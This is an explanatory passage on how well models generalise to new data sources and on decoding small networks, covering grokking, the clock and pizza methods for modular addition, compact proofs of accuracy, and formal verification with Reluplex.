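Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that a model's accuracy on test data from the same source as its training data can very closely predict its accuracy on data from a different source. They trained more than 3,000 models, including random forests and many kinds of network, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, where a difference of one point matters more.

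CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photos in ten classes. When accuracy on it was plotted against accuracy on a second set of photos collected in nearly the same way, 1,060 models lay close to one straight line, with an R² of 0.997. For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. The models lost accuracy on the new data, but the loss was predictable. The relationship was weaker for wildlife photos from new camera locations, with an R² of 0.88 for networks pre-trained on other photos and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

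Tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data were a clear exception. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the same sources as their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs. They suspected that differences in staining and imaging between hospitals caused much of the shift.

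These results are compatible with the random-seed experiments because the models in those experiments had nearly the same in-source accuracy. A line fitted to models that range from poor to excellent can have a very high R² and still be useless for choosing among the best. The 50 image classifiers differed by about 0.1 points on ordinary photos, far too little to explain a spread of 2.4 points on pixelated ones.

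This matters when choosing between a tree and a network on a small dataset, because their learning curves often end within a few points of each other. Accuracy on data from the training source is then good evidence that both will beat a much weaker model in a similar place, but poor evidence about which of the two will do better there.

### Learning curves for a new source

TableShift used one training-set size for each task. Varying the size would show whether more data from the old source still improves performance on the new one. Performance on both sources might rise together, or performance on the new source might level off early, in which case paying for more records from the old source would be a waste.

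The out-of-source curve might even fall. Suppose 2% of patients at one hospital have a code that always means "high risk" there. A model that hasn't learned this gets half of them right. A training set of 100 contains about two such patients, while one of 10,000 contains about 200, enough for the model to learn the code. In-source accuracy then rises by 1 point. At a second hospital, 20% of patients have the code, and it always means "low risk". If the model got half of them right before, it now gets them all wrong, and its accuracy there falls by 10 points.

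A useful experiment would plot both curves for a tree and a network, with several random seeds at each training-set size and more than one new source. It could also add labelled examples from the new source to the training set. Ben-David and colleagues analyse this case by weighting examples from the original and new sources differently. The best weighting depends on the number of examples from each source and how much the sources differ. Plotting performance against the number of new examples would show how many a hospital needs to collect before it can rely on its own data.

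For images, Miller and colleagues gathered most of the data needed for such a curve. They trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training set, and tested them on both the original source and the new photos. The results fell on the same line as those of models trained on the full set, with an R² of 0.99. They plotted the two accuracies against each other rather than against training-set size, but the relationship is close enough to calculate the out-of-source learning curve from the in-source one. This would not work for the tissue images, where two models at the same point on the in-source curve could be 45 points apart in accuracy at the new hospital.

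## Small networks whose workings have been decoded

Networks that differ only in their random seed can score nearly the same on held-out data and still behave differently on new data. Their weights might explain why, but even the restaurant network's 49 weights are hard to interpret. Since 2022, though, researchers have worked out how some much larger networks produce their answers. The most thoroughly studied ones do arithmetic, where anyone can calculate the right answer for every possible input.

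### A delayed rise in held-out accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in arithmetic tables. One table shows division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses the numbers 0 to 96, then starts again from 0, so 90 + 10 = 3. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 6 comes after 5.

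They trained the network on half of the table. Its training accuracy came close to 100% within 1,000 steps, but its held-out accuracy stayed near chance, about 1%, until roughly step 100,000. It then climbed to nearly 100% after almost a million steps. Power and colleagues named this delayed rise grokking. Someone who stopped training at step 10,000 would have found a generalisation gap of nearly 100 points and concluded that the network could only memorise.

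The delay grows as the training set shrinks. In another table, each entry is the result of combining two rearrangements of five objects, which makes 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. When the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the table (144 entries) from it increased the median number of steps to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, cutting the training set from 30% to 25% of the table makes training five to eight times as long.

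The learning curve for such a task therefore depends on when training stops. A network trained for more steps reaches 99% with fewer examples, which moves the curve to the left. Fisher and McKusick's 1989 curves had a similar problem.

Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the other training methods tested. For some tables, the network never learned to fill in the blanks within the allowed steps. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed even when the training set contained 95% of the table.

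Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) decoded a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. The network is a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units and more than 220,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and held out the rest for testing. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100%.

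The network turns addition into rotation:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The number a sits at the angle wa, which the network represents by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns, so numbers that are equal modulo 113 sit at the same point.
2. It finds the position of the sum from the positions of a and b, using two identities from trigonometry:

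   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It gives every candidate answer c a score, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and answers with the candidate that has the highest total.

For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. With k = 14, each unit is a turn of 44.6°. After removing full turns, 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° after removing another full turn, the same angle as 17.

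One frequency isn't enough in practice, because some wrong answers score too close to 1. Candidate 9 scores 0.998 with k = 14 but −0.990 with k = 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. Candidate 1 is harder to exclude because it scores 0.994 and 0.962 on those frequencies, but it scores −0.65 on a third, k = 52. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Step 2 requires multiplication, which a weighted sum can't do. The network's attention can, because it multiplies information from each number by a weight that depends on both numbers. The network learned this method by backpropagation from 3,831 examples.

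### How strong is the evidence?

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's internal values rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. They then examined the weights that convert the hidden units' outputs into scores for the 113 answers. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55%. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

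A network might contain such patterns without using them, so they also tested the explanation by ablation (removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect). Removing the ten patterns from the hidden units' outputs raised the average penalty, −log q, from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only the ten patterns halved the original penalty. Four more networks, trained from other seeds, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed.

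This is strong evidence about how the network works, but it doesn't prove that every answer is right. The sum of cosines leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained, and 79 of the 512 hidden units do not closely follow a single frequency. The unexplained part could in principle change some answers. Running the network on all 12,769 pairs, as Thrun's network was run on all 432 robots, would show whether it does, without relying on the trigonometric analysis.

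### What happened during the delay

Once they knew the final method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier copies of the network. They measured how well each copy did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training examples without them. Training had three stages:

- **Passes 0 to 1,400:** the network memorised the training examples and made no use of the five frequencies.
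- **Passes 1,400 to 9,400:** circle arithmetic gradually took over on the training examples, while performance on held-out examples hardly changed.
- **Passes 9,400 to 14,000:** weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and held-out performance improved suddenly.

At pass 9,000, the network's method was already largely in place, but the held-out score did not reflect it. These measurements required decoding the finished network first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically apply such measures to earlier stages of training retroactively, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

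The size of the training set again mattered. The network generalised without a delay when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but didn't generalise within 40,000 passes when trained on 10% or 20%. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising takes more weight as the training set grows, while circle arithmetic takes the same amount regardless of its size. Weight decay therefore favours circle arithmetic once the training set is large enough.

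None of Nanda and colleagues' networks learned modular addition without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. But Power and colleagues' division network was trained without weight decay and still improved after a long delay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities during training may sometimes have the same effect as weight decay.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks add numbers differently but just as accurately. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. They use the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues found, because it adds angles the way one adds hours on a clock face. Some of their networks used another method, which they named the "Pizza".

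A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it computes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face with 12 hours, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each sum has its own line, so the line on which the midpoint falls determines the answer.

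The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the pairs have different sums, 8 and 10. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with above 90% with three circles.

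The Pizza method needs absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, while the Clock needs multiplication. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the role of attention, the networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza. Held-out accuracy was 100% either way, so it could not show which method a network used.

Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect held-out accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. In networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Other networks placed the numbers along lines or on three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust finding across many studies of modular addition, so the low share may partly reflect the unusually wide range of designs in this experiment.

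McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In their account, the hidden units for each frequency narrow down the possible answers in a similar but less exact way, and several frequencies together leave only one answer. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

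*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports the view that Clock and Pizza networks are similar. It reports Clock networks that have the same internal disc shape as Pizza networks. Whether two networks use the same method depends partly on how detailed the description is, but a proof about a particular network has to account for the details.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

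In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of this kind to prove how accurate a network must be. They trained 151 transformers, differing only in random seed, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has 8,320 weights, and there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. On average, an increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. If the input is 40, 38, 12 and 5, the number 40 gets about 92% of the attention and almost all the rest goes to 38. If the input is 40, 39, 39 and 39, the number 40 gets only about 53%.

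A proof in this setting has two parts. One is a program that calculates a number from the network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by how many arithmetic operations the program needs. These are some of their results, averaged over the 151 networks:

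| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input (brute force) | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder addition of worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder error estimate for one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input, so it gives the exact accuracy. The cubic proof runs it only on inputs with at most three different numbers. Suppose the input is (50, 12, 30, 20). The proof checks simpler inputs made from the same numbers, such as (50, 12, 12, 20) and (50, 30, 30, 20), which all keep 50 as the largest number and 20 in last place. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original.

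The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of a number. They calculate this main effect and assume the worst case for everything else in the network. If the network might give a wrong answer under that assumption, the proof counts the input as an error.

This is why shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and ten unexplained effects can each change the lead by 1 point in either direction. If the effects are independent, they mostly cancel and change the lead by about 3 points. A proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for a change of 10, enough to reverse the answer. Gross and colleagues found that such worst cases could add up until the guarantee was worthless, even when the actual errors were small. Among sub-cubic proofs of one type, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that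 fitted the explanation more closely.

A random test is better than a proof for estimating average accuracy alone. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random inputs are enough for a margin of error of 1 percentage point. If a network got 99.9% of them right, its estimated accuracy would be higher than the cubic proof can guarantee. But the proof carries no risk of an unlucky sample, and it identifies specific inputs that the network is certain to get right.

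Short proofs matter more as problems grow. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, far too many to run. The cubic proof would need only about six times as much computation, though its guarantee might be lower.

Researchers have since applied the approach to modular addition and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that this work produced useful guarantees, and that more detailed explanations led to better ones. It also reports that the approach is hard to extend to larger networks, mainly because the proofs are difficult to write and people have so far written them by hand.

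### Trees that imitate a network

Another approach is to grow a tree that mimics the network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented a program called TREPAN that does this. TREPAN can generate new inputs and use the network to label them, so the lower leaves of its trees don't have to be based on only a handful of training examples, as ID3's often are.

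The tree's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network, while its accuracy is the share on which it gives the right answer. If a network is 90% accurate on a yes-or-no question and a tree has 95% fidelity to it, the tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on which of the two is right when they disagree.

Craven and Shavlik report that TREPAN's trees were faithful to the networks and accurate, but these two aims can conflict. If a pneumonia network has learned that asthma is protective, a faithful tree will include that harmful rule. A tree without the rule might be safer to use, but it would misrepresent the network.

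A decision tree can reproduce some networks exactly without helping to explain them. In modular addition, as in the parity function, changing any one input changes the answer, so every pair of numbers needs its own leaf. An exact tree for the network that adds modulo 113 therefore has 12,769 leaves. It is no easier to understand than the table of answers, whereas the explanation in terms of angles takes half a page.

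### Checking a stated property

A program can also check a property of a network for all inputs without explaining how the network works. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to do this for networks with ReLU units. Once we fix which units are on and which are off (outputting zero), the network is a set of linear equations, which standard methods can solve.

A network with one input, x, between 0 and 3, and two ReLU units shows a limit of Thrun's validity intervals, which track only the range of each unit. The first unit outputs x, and the second outputs x − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts the second output from the first, and the result never exceeds 1. Validity intervals can't prove this, because they allow the first unit to be 3 while the second is 0. Considering separately the cases where the second unit is off and on does prove it. If the unit is off, x is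 at most 1 and so is the result. If it is on, the result is x − (x − 1) = 1.

Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex splits units only when it has to, and that many problems need few splits. Reluplex was tested on networks for ACAS Xu, a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. These networks were about ten times as large as those earlier methods could handle.

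Such a method could help with the asthma problem by checking one property: changing "asthma" from no to yes never lowers the predicted risk, whatever the patient's other attributes. For a network with ReLU units, a solver could compare two copies of the network, one given a patient with asthma and the other given the same patient without it. The result would cover every possible patient, including kinds that never appeared in the records, and the check would not require knowing who would survive. But a person has to choose the property, and a network that satisfies it could still have a similar fault involving chest pain.

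### Networks with most weights set to zero

The networks described so far were trained in the usual way and decoded afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks to be easier to decode. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

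The networks learned to continue Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the average penalty at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than the circuits from ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

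The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One hidden unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quoted text has to end, attention finds the opening mark and copies its type.

A second circuit closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It computes the average number of opening brackets per symbol in the preceding code. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the network would fail on long lists. The complete network did fail on them, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. A held-out test made up mostly of short lists might not have revealed this fault.

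These explanations are still partial. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses nine of them. Some components also respond to other things in other kinds of code.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. Explaining a weight by itself does not show how it combines with the others.

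Sparse networks are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million weights in total. A network trained from scratch on one small table can be far smaller than the modular addition network, but it may still be hard to decode. Modular addition has a short exact rule that mathematicians already knew, whereas the survival of heart patients may have no such rule, so a network that predicts it may have no short description.

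Full checks of larger networks cover even less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that methods for checking whole sets of inputs did not yet work at the scale of pre-trained transformers, even when they checked only the outputs. The paper's own guarantees about a network's internal workings hold only for small changes to a given input.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a solver to check circuits that close quotation marks and brackets. In a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, Somani replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs and adjusted how the network uses their output. His guarantees apply only to this modified network and a stated set of inputs. The quotation-mark circuit needs only three connections. On the closely related task of choosing the type of bracket, the extracted circuit matched the network exactly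 only when he kept all 144 attention heads.
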